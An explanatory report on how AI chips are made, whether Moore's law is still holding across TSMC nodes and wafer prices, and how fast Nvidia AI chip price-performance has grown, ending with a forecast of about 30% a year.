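# Can AI labour scale up chip fabrication and industry, and will Moore's law continue?

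## What is being asked, and how are AI chips made?

AI developers need large numbers of specialised computer chips to train a model and more of them to run it for users, so forecasting AI partly means forecasting how many chips factories will make and how good each one will be. For half a century, improvements in chips looked easy to forecast because Moore's law held well enough for people to plan around it. Moore's law is the regular doubling of the number of transistors, or electronic switches, on a chip (about every two years since 1975), and more transistors meant more computing. This report asks two questions. The older is whether that improvement is ending. The newer is whether AI labour, meaning work that AI does in place of people, could multiply the output of chip factories and the rest of industry much faster than human workers have.

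The answers matter for timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a given level, because developers can only use the computing power they can get until then. They also matter for takeoff, the speed at which AI and its effects grow after that, because AI systems working as engineers could help make chips that run more of these systems.

More AI computing can come from more chips, better chips, or software that gets more out of existing chips. These gains multiply. A developer with twice as many chips, each 50% faster, and software that needs half the computation for the same task can do six times the work. AI could in principle speed up any of the three, but they take very different amounts of time. New software can run on existing chips the day it is finished. A new chip can take over two years and more than $100 million to develop, according to Stanford University's *The Stanford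 Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026). A new factory takes even longer. C.C. Wei, who runs the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, said that building one takes two to three years and ramping up production takes another one to two, in remarks that SemiWiki reported in 2026. The construction lag is the time between committing the money and getting the first output.

The answer also depends on what kind of work AI can do. Cognitive AI labour covers research, engineering and management, roughly whatever a person could do at a computer. Physical AI labour needs robots. If AI can do only cognitive work, people still have to pour the concrete, install the pipework and repair the machines. Full automation means that machines can do every task that production needs.

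### From design to data centre

Nvidia's Blackwell is a useful example of how AI chips (processors for training or running AI models) are made. Nvidia designs it and pays other firms to make it. Such companies are called "fabless" because they own no fabs, the factories that make chips on silicon wafers. Qualcomm and AMD are also fabless, while Intel and Samsung both design and manufacture chips.

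Chip design is desk work, in which engineers arrange billions of transistors with electronic design automation software and license ready-made blocks for common functions. The OECD's *Understanding the semiconductor value chain* attributes about half of the industry's added value to design, which needs relatively little physical capital, and nearly two-thirds of its capital spending to wafer fabrication. Both shares come from a 2021 industry study that predates the boom in AI chips, so they are only a rough guide now. They still suggest that cognitive AI labour could achieve something in design without new buildings, but would be limited by the need for them in fabrication.

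Nvidia sends the finished design to the fab as a file of geometric patterns, a step engineers call tape-out. The fab uses the file to make photomasks, which carry the patterns for printing. Masks for advanced chips often cost tens of millions of dollars, and a mistake found after that point is likely to add tens of millions more and months of delay (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's Rubin GPU and Vera CPU taped out*).

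TSMC then makes the chip. It had about 90% of the world's advanced chip manufacturing in 2024, according to Stanford University, with Samsung a distant second among contract manufacturers. Each generation of manufacturing process is called a node, such as TSMC's N3 or the newer N2. The number in a node's name once gave the size of the chip's smallest feature, such as 130 nanometres, but it no longer corresponds to any physical measurement.

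Fabrication starts with a polished disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 millimetres wide. Li (2023), in *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*, describes the cycle that follows:

- Deposition lays a thin film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material on the wafer.
- A coating of resist, which reacts to light, goes on top.
- Lithography projects the mask's pattern onto the resist, with optics that shrink it on the way.
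- Developing and etching open up the pattern, using gases or chemical baths.
- Ion implantation fires charged atoms into parts of the silicon to tune how well they conduct, and so creates the transistors.

After that the remaining resist comes off and the next layer begins. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, and each must align with the ones below to within nanometres, according to ASML's *How microchips are made*. ASML is the Dutch firm that makes the printing machines. Its deep ultraviolet models print the coarser layers. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and only ASML sells EUV machines. Leading-edge chips, those made on the newest nodes, require them. Before TSMC's N3 node reached volume production, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that each N3 wafer would need 30 to 35 EUV exposures, and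 that a fab with ten EUV machines could therefore process only about 15,000 wafers a month.

Estimates of the number of steps vary. ASML's website gives hundreds on one page and thousands on another. TechNode Global, a trade outlet, reports that advanced logic chips can need more than 1,000, which seems a reasonable working figure. Estimates of the time are closer. ASML gives up to four months and Li gives more than three. Both describe this as the time from design to production, but design work takes years, so the figures better fit the time a wafer spends in the fab. According to SemiAnalysis, that time was about three months on TSMC's N5 and is much longer on N3.

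Wafers spend most of those months waiting for a machine, according to the engineering site EmbeddedRelated. Fabs track how long wafers take in days per layer. Around 2016 TSMC's goal was one day, and it had reached 0.6 on several nodes, the design-software company Cadence reported at the time. At one day per layer, a hundred layers take a little over three months. Better scheduling could therefore reduce the waiting, though a fab that keeps very expensive machines busy will always have queues.

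A saw cuts the finished wafer into individual chips, or dies, and testing identifies the ones that work. The share that works is called the yield. Yield matters more for big chips because a wafer may hold only a few dozen of them. If a wafer holds 60 dies and the yield is 75%, the fab throws 15 away.

A working die must be packaged with memory to become an AI chip. Blackwell combines two large processor dies with eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), according to the electronics trade publication I-Connect007. Each stack is a pile of memory chips with wires running vertically through it, and it sits beside the processor to supply data fast enough. Memory and processors are manufactured so differently that nobody can put both on one piece of silicon. TSMC's packaging method, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), mounts them side by side on an interposer, a separate piece of silicon that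 carries the wiring between them. A film in the keynote *NVIDIA at COMPUTEX 2025* (2025) shows 32 processor dies and 128 memory stacks going onto a single interposer wafer, enough for 16 packages.

HBM and advanced packaging also have few suppliers. South Korea's SK Hynix was at first the only maker of HBM, and that business has made it the largest producer of working memory (DRAM) of any kind. Samsung and Micron now compete with it, although before Nvidia's next chip, Rubin, began to ship, SemiAnalysis judged that Micron was effectively out of the running to supply Rubin's memory. TSMC shares the packaging work with the specialist firms SPIL and Amkor. In late 2025 all of TSMC's CoWoS sites were in Taiwan, so even Blackwell wafers from its new Arizona fab had to be shipped to Taiwan for packaging.

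The remaining steps are closer to ordinary electronics manufacturing. The testing firm KYEC runs each package for several hours in an oven at 125 degrees Celsius. At Foxconn, robots place more than 10,000 components on each circuit board. Technicians at Foxconn, Wistron, Quanta and other firms then assemble racks that hold 72 Blackwell processors and 1.2 million parts. According to Stanford University, each rack gives off 120 kilowatts of heat. A typical American household uses about one kilowatt on average. Air cannot carry away that much heat from a rack, so the data centre has to pipe in liquid. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, put the price of a one-gigawatt site at $60 billion to $80 billion in the same keynote. A gigawatt could power at most about 8,300 of these racks, or 600,000 processors, before allowing for cooling.

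NVIDIA (2026) counts more than 350 factories in 30 countries in the supply chain for its Vera Rubin systems. Multiplying the output of AI chips requires expanding nearly all of that chain together. Doubling the number of EUV machines would do little to raise output if the supply of HBM stayed the same.

### Three readings of Moore's law

"Moore's law" can refer to at least three trends. One is density, the number of transistors in a given area of chip. Another is the cost per transistor, which, according to Stanford University, is what Intel co-founder Gordon Moore was describing in 1965. A third is price-performance, the number of computing operations per second that a dollar of hardware buys, which is what AI forecasters mostly care about. For decades the distinction hardly mattered, because the cost of making a chip depended very little on how many components it had. When density doubled,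 the cost per transistor halved and buyers got more computing for their money.

That link breaks once wafers on a new node cost much more than wafers on the old one. If density and wafer cost both double, the cost per transistor stays the same. But if designers use the extra transistors for circuits that do the arithmetic AI needs, the new chip might do three times the work at twice the price, so price-performance would still rise by half. Price also includes the seller's profit, so price-performance can change even when the engineering doesn't.

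There is evidence of such a break. A Stanford University chart shows the cost per transistor levelling off from about 2012, but it is based on a 2019 industry talk and doesn't establish what has happened on newer nodes. In *TSMC’s 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?*, Patel and Ahmad (2022) examined one of those nodes and concluded that shrinking transistors now costs more and that Moore's law is therefore dead "in economic terms". Neither finding means that transistor density has stopped rising.

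Even the number of transistors per chip is now ambiguous, because a "chip" may be a package of several dies. Rubin has 336 billion transistors, 60% more than Blackwell's 208 billion. A maker can raise that number by putting more silicon in the package, with no gain in density, and the interposer adds to the cost of every transistor on it. Huang claimed in his keynote that performance had risen 4,000-fold in six years, which he called "extreme Moore's law". He was comparing whole computing units, whose gains come partly from joining chips together. His figure also leaves out price, and it does not match any of the three readings.

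### Growth rates and doubling times

Forecasts of chip output usually come as a percentage a year, which is hard to picture. The doubling time, the time a growing quantity takes to double, is easier. It equals ln 2 (about 0.693) divided by the continuous growth rate, and for a quantity that grows by a fraction g each year the continuous rate is ln(1 + g). So:

doubling time in years = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

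At growth of 14% a year, roughly what industry forecasts have given for leading-edge capacity, output doubles in 0.693 / 0.131, or 5.3 years. At 100% a year, it doubles in exactly one year. Over a decade, output grows by a factor of 3.7 at 14% a year and 1,024 at 100%.

Growth rates can be misread in two ways. First, economic models often state a continuous rate, meaning that growth compounds at every instant. A continuous rate of 100% a year doubles output in about eight months, instead of the twelve it takes when growth compounds once a year. At 14% the difference is small, 5.0 years instead of 5.3. Second, "25% faster growth" can be mistaken for an increase of 25 percentage points. Applied to a rate of 14%, it means 17.5% a year, which doubles output in 4.3 years. Adding 25 percentage points would give 39% a year and a doubling time of 2.1 years.

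## Are transistors still getting denser and cheaper?

Moore's original claim, made while he ran research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, was about cost. He noticed that at any given time, a certain number of components per chip minimised the cost of each one. Adding components to a simple chip spread the cost of the silicon and package over more of them, but past some point a crowded chip was so likely to contain a defect that the cost per component rose again. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) put the cheapest number at about 50. He said it had been doubling roughly every year and would reach 65,000 by 1975, and he expected the cost per component to fall by 90% within five years. His trend line ran through only five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, a short history of the law.

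The annual doubling held for those ten years, and Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, attributed it to larger chips and cleverer design as well as smaller components. The number of components on the most complex chips had grown about 65,000-fold since 1959. Chips had become 20 times larger, and finer lines had made components about 32 times denser, which together explain a factor of 640. The remaining factor of about 100 came from cleverer circuits and devices, mainly ways to waste less of the chip's surface. Moore thought this cleverness could add at most another factor of four. Without it, he expected the doubling to slow to every two years by the end of the decade, which is the version of Moore's law people quote now.

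### Dennard scaling

For about thirty years, smaller transistors were also faster and used less energy. The engineer Robert Dennard explained why in 1974. If a chipmaker shrinks every dimension of a transistor by a factor of 1.4 and lowers its voltage by the same factor, twice as many transistors fit in the same area. Each can switch 1.4 times as often, so a chip of the same size does about 2.8 times as much switching per second. The energy of each switch is proportional to the transistor's capacitance times the square of the voltage. Capacitance falls by a factor of 1.4 and the squared voltage by a factor of two, so the energy per switch falls by a factor of about 2.8. This cancels the increase in switching, and the chip gives off the same heat per square millimetre as before.

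All of this, now known as Dennard scaling, required the voltage to keep falling. A transistor turns on when the voltage at its gate passes a threshold, and even when it is off some current leaks through. This leakage rises exponentially as the threshold falls, at a rate that depends on temperature, which doesn't shrink with the transistor. Eventually chipmakers couldn't lower the threshold any further without wasting too much power. They could still have cut the supply voltage, but doing that without lowering the threshold makes the transistor slower. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) dates the break to the 130-nanometre generation, after which supply voltages fell slowly or not at all. The insulating layer under the gate set a second limit, because it leaks badly once it is less than seven atoms thick, according to The Shape of Code's *Dennard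 scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026). The clock speeds of ordinary processors stopped rising in 2007.

Transistors kept shrinking, but smaller transistors were no longer automatically faster, and designers had to work within a power budget. Horowitz and colleagues explained that one way to do this is to replace one circuit running at full speed with two running at half speed, which do the same work with less energy. This only helps if the work can be split into parallel parts, as AI's arithmetic can.

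### Density by node

According to *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm* (LaPedus, 2025), chipmakers used to release a new process every 18 to 24 months, each time aiming to shrink the main features to 0.7 times their previous size. That halves the area of a transistor and doubles density. They now take 24 to 36 months, and the table shows how much smaller the improvements have become.

The technical gains are TSMC's own claims, many of them stated as "up to" a given amount. Most come from TSMC's *Optimized for Mobile and AI* and its conference papers. WikiChip Fuse's *N3E Replaces N3; Comes In Many Flavors* (2022) and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm-class chips* relay the company's figures for N3E and N2. TSMC negotiates wafer prices privately, so the prices here are press reports and estimates. HWCooling's *TSMC's 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly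 expensive* and Sims's *TSMC's 2nm wafer prices hit $30,000 as SRAM yields reportedly hit 90%* (2025) collected them (SRAM is the fast memory built into the processor).

| Node | Volume production | Compared with | Logic density | SRAM | Speed gain, or power saving | Wafer price (press estimates) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N7 | 2018 | N16 | 3x | – | 30%, or 55% | $10,000 |
| N5 | 2020 | N7 | 1.84x | 0.021 µm² cell | 15%, or 30% | $16,000 |
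| N3E | late 2023 | N5 | 1.6x | same cell, no gain | 15–20%, or 30–35% | $18,000–20,000 |
| N2 | late 2025 | N3E | up to 1.2x | same cell, 1.1x density | 10–15%, or 25–30% | $30,000 |
| A16 | planned, 2026–27 | N2P | up to 1.1x (whole chip) | – | 8–10%, or 15–20% | up to $45,000 |
| A14 | planned, 2028 | N2 | over 1.2x | – | 10–15%, or 25–30% | up to $45,000 |

N2P is a slightly faster version of N2 with the same design rules. TSMC's website still lists A16 for 2026, but Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) reports a delay to 2027.

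Logic density is still rising, but well behind Moore's pace. Multiplying the gains for N3E and N2 shows that N2's logic is about 1.9 times as dense as N5's. TSMC took roughly five and a half years to get from N5 to N2, and doubling every two years would have raised density nearly sevenfold in that time. The total gain from N5 to N2 is the same whichever version of N3 is used as the intermediate step.

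TSMC's roadmap has density rising even more slowly. TSMC (2026) plans to follow A14 with A13 in 2029, and A13 takes 6% less area than A14. If both arrive on time, logic density will have risen by a little under 30% in three to four years. At that rate, it takes about a decade to double.

SRAM has shrunk less than logic. An SRAM cell, which stores one bit, took up 0.021 square micrometres on N5, and WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) reported that the cell on N3E was the same size. It is still that size on N2, according to TSMC's *Memory*. The 10% gain in SRAM density on N2 came from the circuitry around the cells. LaPedus explains that N2's new transistors have a better ratio of on-current to off-current, which let TSMC connect 512 cells to each wire instead of 256, so the array needs less supporting circuitry. The cell on Intel's competing 18A process is also 0.021 square micrometres.

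When SRAM cells don't shrink but the rest of the chip does, SRAM takes up a growing share of the chip's area. WikiChip Fuse calculated this share for a hypothetical chip with 10 billion transistors, 40% of them in SRAM. The SRAM would fill 17.6% of the area on N16, 22.5% on N5 and nearly 30% on N3. This is a particular problem for AI chips that rely on large amounts of memory next to the arithmetic units.

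For this reason TSMC also publishes a "chip density", calculated for a chip that is 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analog circuits (the parts that handle continuous signals). Analog circuits became about 1.1 times denser between N5 and N3E, so chip density rose about 1.3 times (0.5 × 1.6 + 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 1.1). From N3E to N2 it rose 1.15 times. The gain for an actual chip depends on its mix, but 1.15 is a more realistic guide than 1.2 to what most buyers got from N2.

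### Price per transistor

If yield stays the same, the price per transistor changes by the ratio of the new wafer price to the old, divided by the ratio of the densities. Take a wafer that goes from $20,000 to $30,000 while density rises by 15%, which is about what the press reports and TSMC's chip density imply for the move from N3E to N2:

1.5 / 1.15 = 1.30

Each transistor costs 30% more. Assuming a more generous density gain of 23%, each still costs 22% more (1.5 / 1.23 = 1.22). Density would have to rise by 50% to keep the price per transistor level.

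By the same calculation, transistors got cheaper at earlier nodes. Between N7 and N5, the wafer price rose 1.6-fold and logic density rose 1.84-fold, so a logic transistor got about 13% cheaper. Between N5 and N3E, the cost per transistor fell by somewhere between 4% and 13%, based on chip density. That fits SemiAnalysis's judgement that density gains on N3 were at best slightly larger than the increase in wafer cost. But if A16 wafers do sell for $45,000, transistors on A16 will cost at least a third more than transistors on N2.

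A better-known claim puts the turning point much earlier, at the 28-nanometre node that TSMC introduced in 2011. In 2014 Zvi Or-Bach, who ran the chip-technology firm MonolithIC, observed that the cost of 100 million logic gates had stopped falling at that node. Sims reports in *Google manager claims Moore's Law has been dead for 10 years* that Milind Shah, Google's head of chip packaging, supported him at a 2023 engineering conference with a chart in which the price had stayed flat since.

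Going by the wafer prices that HWCooling gives, logic transistors probably got somewhat cheaper rather than staying flat in price. A 28-nanometre wafer cost about $3,000 in 2014 and an N7 wafer about $10,000 in 2018, 3.3 times as much. But N7 fits three times as much logic as N16 into the same area, and N16 was itself denser than 28 nanometres. Buyers no longer kept nearly all of the gain from shrinking, as they had when the price of a wafer rose only from $2,000 to $3,000 in a decade that spanned several generations. Neither Shah's chart nor the press estimates come from TSMC's accounts, so neither is precise enough to distinguish a flat cost from a slowly falling one.

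The analyst Bajarin goes further in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (2026), arguing that cost per transistor stayed nearly flat for years, through N3E, but now rises at N2 and A16. He estimates that a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 to manufacture on N5 and will cost about $11 on A16, with a plausible range from the high single digits to the low teens. He is more confident that the cost is rising than he is in the exact figures. His model is proprietary, and he sells the full report. His range depends partly on "wafer pricing", so it isn't independent of the press figures above.

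### Price and cost

That dependence matters because the price of a wafer includes TSMC's profit as well as its costs, and AI companies want more advanced chips than TSMC can produce. More factories or a stronger competitor could lower a price that is high because of scarcity, but if the process itself has become more expensive, lowering the price would require improving the process.

Higher manufacturing costs certainly account for some of the increase. N3 needed several EUV exposures for a single layer where N5 had needed one, and *TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details* attributes N3's higher manufacturing cost to these extra exposures. TSMC went back to single exposures for some layers on N3E and accepted a somewhat lower density.

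Bajarin also gives figures for capital, which allow a rough test that leaves TSMC's profit out. Capacity for 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion to build for N5 and an estimated $28 billion to $30 billion for N2 and A16. One reason is that chipmakers can reuse less of their old equipment, because the newest transistors have a different structure. Over five years of full production such a fab makes 3 million wafers, so capital comes to about $5,300 per wafer on N5 and $9,300 to $10,000 on N2. (Five years is only an illustration, and the ratio would be the same for any lifetime.)

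N2 has about 1.5 times the chip density of N5, but its capital cost per wafer has risen by more than that, so its capital cost per transistor is 17% to 25% higher. For logic alone, which is 1.9 times as dense, capital cost per transistor is slightly lower. The reported wafer price rose by $14,000 from N5 to N2, and capital accounts for only about $4,000 to $4,700 of that. The rest is some mixture of extra processing steps, materials, research and profit, which the public figures don't separate. Bajarin is probably right that the cost per transistor of a typical AI chip has begun to rise, but the press prices probably overstate the increase.

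Yield could make things worse for chips as large as these, and Bajarin counts it among the clearest causes of the increase.

In the 1990s Moore said his law would fail if the cost of a given area of silicon rose by more than 30%, according to Hutcheson in *The Chip Insider*. Presumably he meant per generation. When density doubled each generation, a 30% rise still left each transistor 35% cheaper, but if density grows by only 15%, the same rise makes each transistor 13% more expensive. Hutcheson adds that inflation alone can now raise the cost per transistor. At 4% a year, prices rise by 8.2% in two years, which more than cancels a 7% gain in density. He concludes that the classic version of the law is broken. None of the wafer prices above are adjusted for inflation, though two years of it at 4% would explain only a small part of a jump from $20,000 to $30,000.

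### Is the law dead?

Chip companies disagree about whether transistors are still getting denser and cheaper, and each tends to hold the view that suits its business. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has declared Moore's law dead several times since 2017 and says that more powerful hardware will inevitably cost more, according to Sims. Some customers have accused him of making excuses for the price of graphics cards. Buyers also have more reason to pay for good chip design, which is what Nvidia sells, if transistors no longer improve much by themselves. He could still be right about transistors, and the evidence from N2 onwards supports him on price per transistor.

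Intel has more to lose if Moore's law is declared over. Its co-founder's law was more fundamental to Intel than to any other firm, according to Intel's *Moore's Law*. The company is also trying to win back its manufacturing lead with its 18A process. Its leaders, like AMD's, have conceded that the law has slowed but say that stacking chips and other techniques can keep delivering worthwhile gains. That claim is about whole products and is compatible with everything in the table.

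ASML benefits if transistors keep shrinking, because each generation of finer printing gives chipmakers a reason to buy new machines. Its latest machines, called High-NA, have optics that print finer lines than existing EUV machines. But TSMC has no plans to use them for any node through 2029, according to Tom's Hardware, so for now ASML's largest opportunity in leading-edge chips is selling more of its existing EUV machines.

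TSMC needs customers to believe that each new node is worth its price, and has justified its price rises by the expense of building 2-nanometre fabs. When it announced A13, which saves 6% of area, it said it was taking density "to new heights". It claims much faster progress in energy-efficient computing, with an improvement of more than 140 times between the 28-nanometre node and N2, as SemiWiki reported. That is a doubling about every two years over the 14 years between those nodes. Energy efficiency may well be the more useful measure for a data centre that is short of electricity, but density has improved more slowly since N5, and the price per transistor is now rising.

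## Are AI chips still improving, and where do the gains come from?

AI chips have improved much faster than the transistors in them. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) collected the specifications of 102 Nvidia data-centre processors released between 2007 and 2025 and fitted a constant growth rate to each measure. Speed here means the peak number of operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI.

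| Measure | Growth a year, all 102 chips (doubling time) | Growth a year, fastest chip of each year (doubling time) |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 62% (1.4 years) | 69% (1.3 years) |
| Memory size | 23% (3.3 years) | 30% (2.7 years) |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% (3.4 years) | 30% (2.7 years) |
| Power | 5% (15 years) | 9% (8.5 years) |
| Launch price | 15% (5.0 years) | 23% (3.4 years) |
| 16-bit speed per dollar | 41% (2.0 years) | about 38% (2.2 years) |
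| 16-bit speed per watt | about 55% (1.6 years) | 55% (1.6 years) |

The prices are the weakest part of the data. Nvidia usually doesn't announce official prices for its best chips and negotiates bulk deals, so the per-dollar rates leave out about a third of the chips. The speeds are theoretical peaks that a chip can reach only briefly before it gets too hot.

The 62% also depends on how you count two design changes. Nvidia's data-centre chips had no 16-bit circuits before 2016, so the study uses 32-bit speed for older chips. In 2017 Nvidia added tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole grids of numbers (matrices) at once, which is most of what an AI model does. Together, the two changes raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, treats ordinary circuits and tensor cores as separate series and gets growth of 36% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues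 object that both kinds of circuit compete for the same space on the chip and so belong in one series. That seems right for describing what buyers got. But the jump from introducing tensor cores can't be repeated, so Epoch's rate is a better starting point for a forecast.

Epoch AI's latest measure of price-performance is the combined computing power of all AI chips sold in a quarter, divided by what buyers paid for them. Epoch finds that it has grown 49% a year since 2023 after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Nearly all of the growth came after mid-2024, when buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives growth of about 40% a year. The fitted trend is steeper because the early quarters were so flat.

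Even 40% is probably too high. Epoch multiplies each chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on, so a chip that runs twice as fast on numbers half as long scores no higher. This correction doesn't fully work for the GB300, a later version of Blackwell that made up over half of spending by the end of 2025, because its 4-bit speed is about three times its 8-bit speed, instead of the usual two. Epoch puts the GB300's performance at roughly 200 times that of Nvidia's P100 from 2016, but its 16-bit speed is only about 130 times as high, so the figure must be based on 4-bit arithmetic. Using the GB300's 16-bit speed instead would reduce growth between the first and last quarters to about 30% a year.

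### Where a thousandfold gain came from

Nvidia has claimed a much faster rate of improvement, known as Huang's law, with performance rising 1,000-fold in the eight years from the P100 to the B200, a Blackwell chip. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that this compares the P100's 19 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers with the B200's 20,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers. The claim is still useful because the gain can be split into its parts. The tensor-core factor below comes from the V100 of 2017, which was about four times as fast with tensor cores as without them.

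| Source of the gain, P100 to B200 | Approximate factor |
|---|---|
| 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit | 4 |
| Skipping zeros | 2 |
| Tensor cores, when Nvidia introduced them | 4 |
| Two dies instead of one | 2 |
| Everything else: denser transistors, larger tensor cores, higher clock speeds, more power | 16 |

"Everything else" doubled every two years, the old pace of Moore's law. The other four rows multiply to a factor of 64, most of which will be hard to repeat.

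Gains from using shorter numbers will run out soonest. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed, but a 4-bit number can take only 16 values and a 2-bit number only four. Even if AI models could tolerate so few values, only two halvings remain between 4 bits and a single bit. Shorter numbers also reduce accuracy, and converting a model to use them adds work. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that the trend can continue.

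Skipping zeros works only when at least two of every four numbers are zero, so many workloads don't benefit. Headline speeds that assume zero-skipping are twice what those workloads can reach.

Nvidia can still give tensor cores more of the chip by taking space from other circuits. It did this with the B300, the chip in the GB300, which has few of the 64-bit circuits that scientific simulations use. AMD's rival chip from the same year is 63 times as fast at 64-bit work. Nvidia can't repeat this gain, because few of those circuits are left to remove.

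Adding dies is easier to repeat. Nvidia moved to two dies per package because a single die was already close to the largest area that lithography machines can print. More could follow, but the buyer pays for each die's silicon and electricity, so extra dies make the package faster without improving performance per dollar much. Raising power has a similar drawback. Nvidia's fastest chip used 171 watts in 2007 and 1,100 in 2025, and data centres can supply more power, but at extra cost.

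Del Sozzo and colleagues therefore doubt that the trends they measured will last. They say the gains from shorter numbers and multiple dies, in particular, may soon diminish.

### From the A100 to Rubin

Comparing two chips at the same precision removes the effect of shorter numbers. The A100 went on sale in 2020 and the B200 about four and a half years later. The speeds and relative prices below come from Epoch AI, and the power ratings and transistor counts come from Nvidia. The price used for the B200 is that of the GB200, which has the same kind of processor.

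| | A100 | B200 | Gain | Gain a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 310 | 2,200 | 7.1x | 55% |
| Transistors | 54 billion | 208 billion | 3.8x | 35% |
| Power | 400 W | 1,000 W | 2.5x | 23% |
| Speed per watt (trillion operations per second) | 0.78 | 2.2 | 2.8x | 26% |
| Speed per dollar (H100 in 2025 = 1) | 0.64 | 1.7 | 2.7x | 25% |

Speed rose sevenfold, but speed per watt and per dollar rose less than threefold because buyers also paid for more silicon and electricity. More than half of the gain in speed came from having more transistors. The number of dies doubled, and each die had 1.9 times as many transistors, close to the 1.84-fold gain in logic density from N7 to N5. The remaining factor of 1.9 came from getting more 16-bit arithmetic out of each transistor.

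These gains are well below the usual estimate for energy efficiency. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) and *AI energy use* both put the improvement at 40% a year. The H100, the generation between the A100 and Blackwell, performed 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per second per watt in 2022. The B300 reached about 2.3 trillion three years later, an increase of about 18% a year. Only the switch to shorter number formats could keep the recent rate near 40%.

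Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation, continues the pattern. Nvidia lists 160 quintillion 16-bit operations per second for a site with 40,000 Rubin processors, or 4,000 trillion each, which is 1.6 times as fast as the fastest versions of Blackwell. Rubin also has 1.6 times as many transistors, so each transistor does no more 16-bit work than before. In 4-bit training, Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as Blackwell, according to Tom's Hardware, so the design improvements have gone almost entirely into shorter number formats.

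Rubin also uses a lot more power. AgentWiki, an unofficial source, puts it at 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts per processor. If that is right, Rubin does 1.7 to 2.2 trillion 16-bit operations per second per watt, slightly fewer than the B300. A developer who still trains in 16-bit would need fewer processors, because each one is faster, but would gain little else from the upgrade.

### The gap between arithmetic and memory

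Peak speed only helps if the memory can supply data fast enough. Between the P100 and Rubin, 16-bit speed rose about 210-fold, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor, rose about 30-fold.

Arithmetic circuits are on the die, so they benefit directly from denser transistors, tensor cores and shorter numbers. Data from memory has to travel between chips, at a rate that depends on the number of wires and the speed of each one. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) brought a large one-off improvement by using many more wires. When Nvidia adopted it in 2016, the highest memory bandwidth among its data-centre chips rose from 333 to 732 gigabytes per second. Since then, the bandwidth of its chips with HBM has grown by 27% a year, still much more slowly than their arithmetic speed.

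How much this matters depends on how often the processor can reuse a number once it has fetched it. Take a language model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training), stored at 16 bits each. It takes up 200 gigabytes and fits in the memory of one Rubin processor, which can read 22 terabytes per second. To write one token, or piece of a word, for a single user, the processor reads every parameter once and does about two operations with it:

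time to read = 200 gigabytes / 22 terabytes per second = 9 milliseconds

time to calculate = 200 billion operations / 4,000 trillion per second = 0.05 milliseconds

The arithmetic circuits would be idle more than 99% of the time, so doubling their speed would make no noticeable difference. The operator can serve many users at once, reading each parameter once and using it for all of them. In this example, it would take about 180 users to keep the arithmetic circuits busy. Even then, the processor has to read each user's conversation separately, so memory becomes the limit again when conversations are long. Training uses each parameter for many tokens at once, so arithmetic speed is a better guide to training performance.

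Delay can matter even when the total amount of work is small. In *Can the Cloud Drive?*, Parsa, Han and Choi (2026) modelled self-driving cars that send their data to an AI model in a data centre. Because of limited memory bandwidth, the AI model takes about 114 milliseconds to generate its output on 2025 hardware, which is too slow for a 100-millisecond limit. They expect new hardware to get below the limit around 2027.

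Shorter numbers help here too, because a 4-bit parameter needs a quarter of the bandwidth of a 16-bit one. Chip designers have also begun to focus more on memory. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. The first figure reflects memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. Both include growth in the number of chips, but the difference suggests that recent hardware has improved faster at running agents than at arithmetic. A shortage of memory chips could slow this improvement.

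### A rate for forecasts

A defensible forecast is that price-performance will grow about 30% a year for the next few years, doubling every 2.6 years. Epoch's sales data show roughly that rate when the GB300 is measured by its 16-bit speed. Growth from the A100 to the B200 was slightly slower, at 25% a year.

It is also plausible for Rubin, depending on the price. If a Rubin processor costs twice as much as a GB200, it would do 1.75 times as much 4-bit training per dollar, a gain of 32% a year over the roughly two years between the two chips. At 16 bits it would do 20% less per dollar, so the forecast depends on developers continuing to move to shorter number formats.

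A reasonable range for growth in computing per dollar is 15% to 50% a year. Growth would be near the bottom if number formats stopped at 4 bits and new transistors cost as much as old ones. Epoch AI found that without tensor cores and shorter number formats, chip speed rose by only about 20% a year, and higher prices offset some of that gain. Staying near the top, close to the 49% Epoch measured, would probably take a rapid move to 4-bit training or lower profit margins at Nvidia. Google's TPU v6e provides more than three times as much computing per dollar as Nvidia's GB200, in part because Epoch counts what Google pays its manufacturers, while the GB200's price includes Nvidia's profit. Competition could pass some of that profit on to buyers.

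If the computing power a dollar buys grows by 15% a year, it doubles in five years. At 30% a year it grows 3.7-fold, and at 50% it grows 7.6-fold. The upper half of the range relies on one-time gains, so it is much harder to defend over ten years than over three. For energy efficiency at a fixed precision, about 20% a year is a better guess than 40%.

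## How much further can chips improve before physics stops them?

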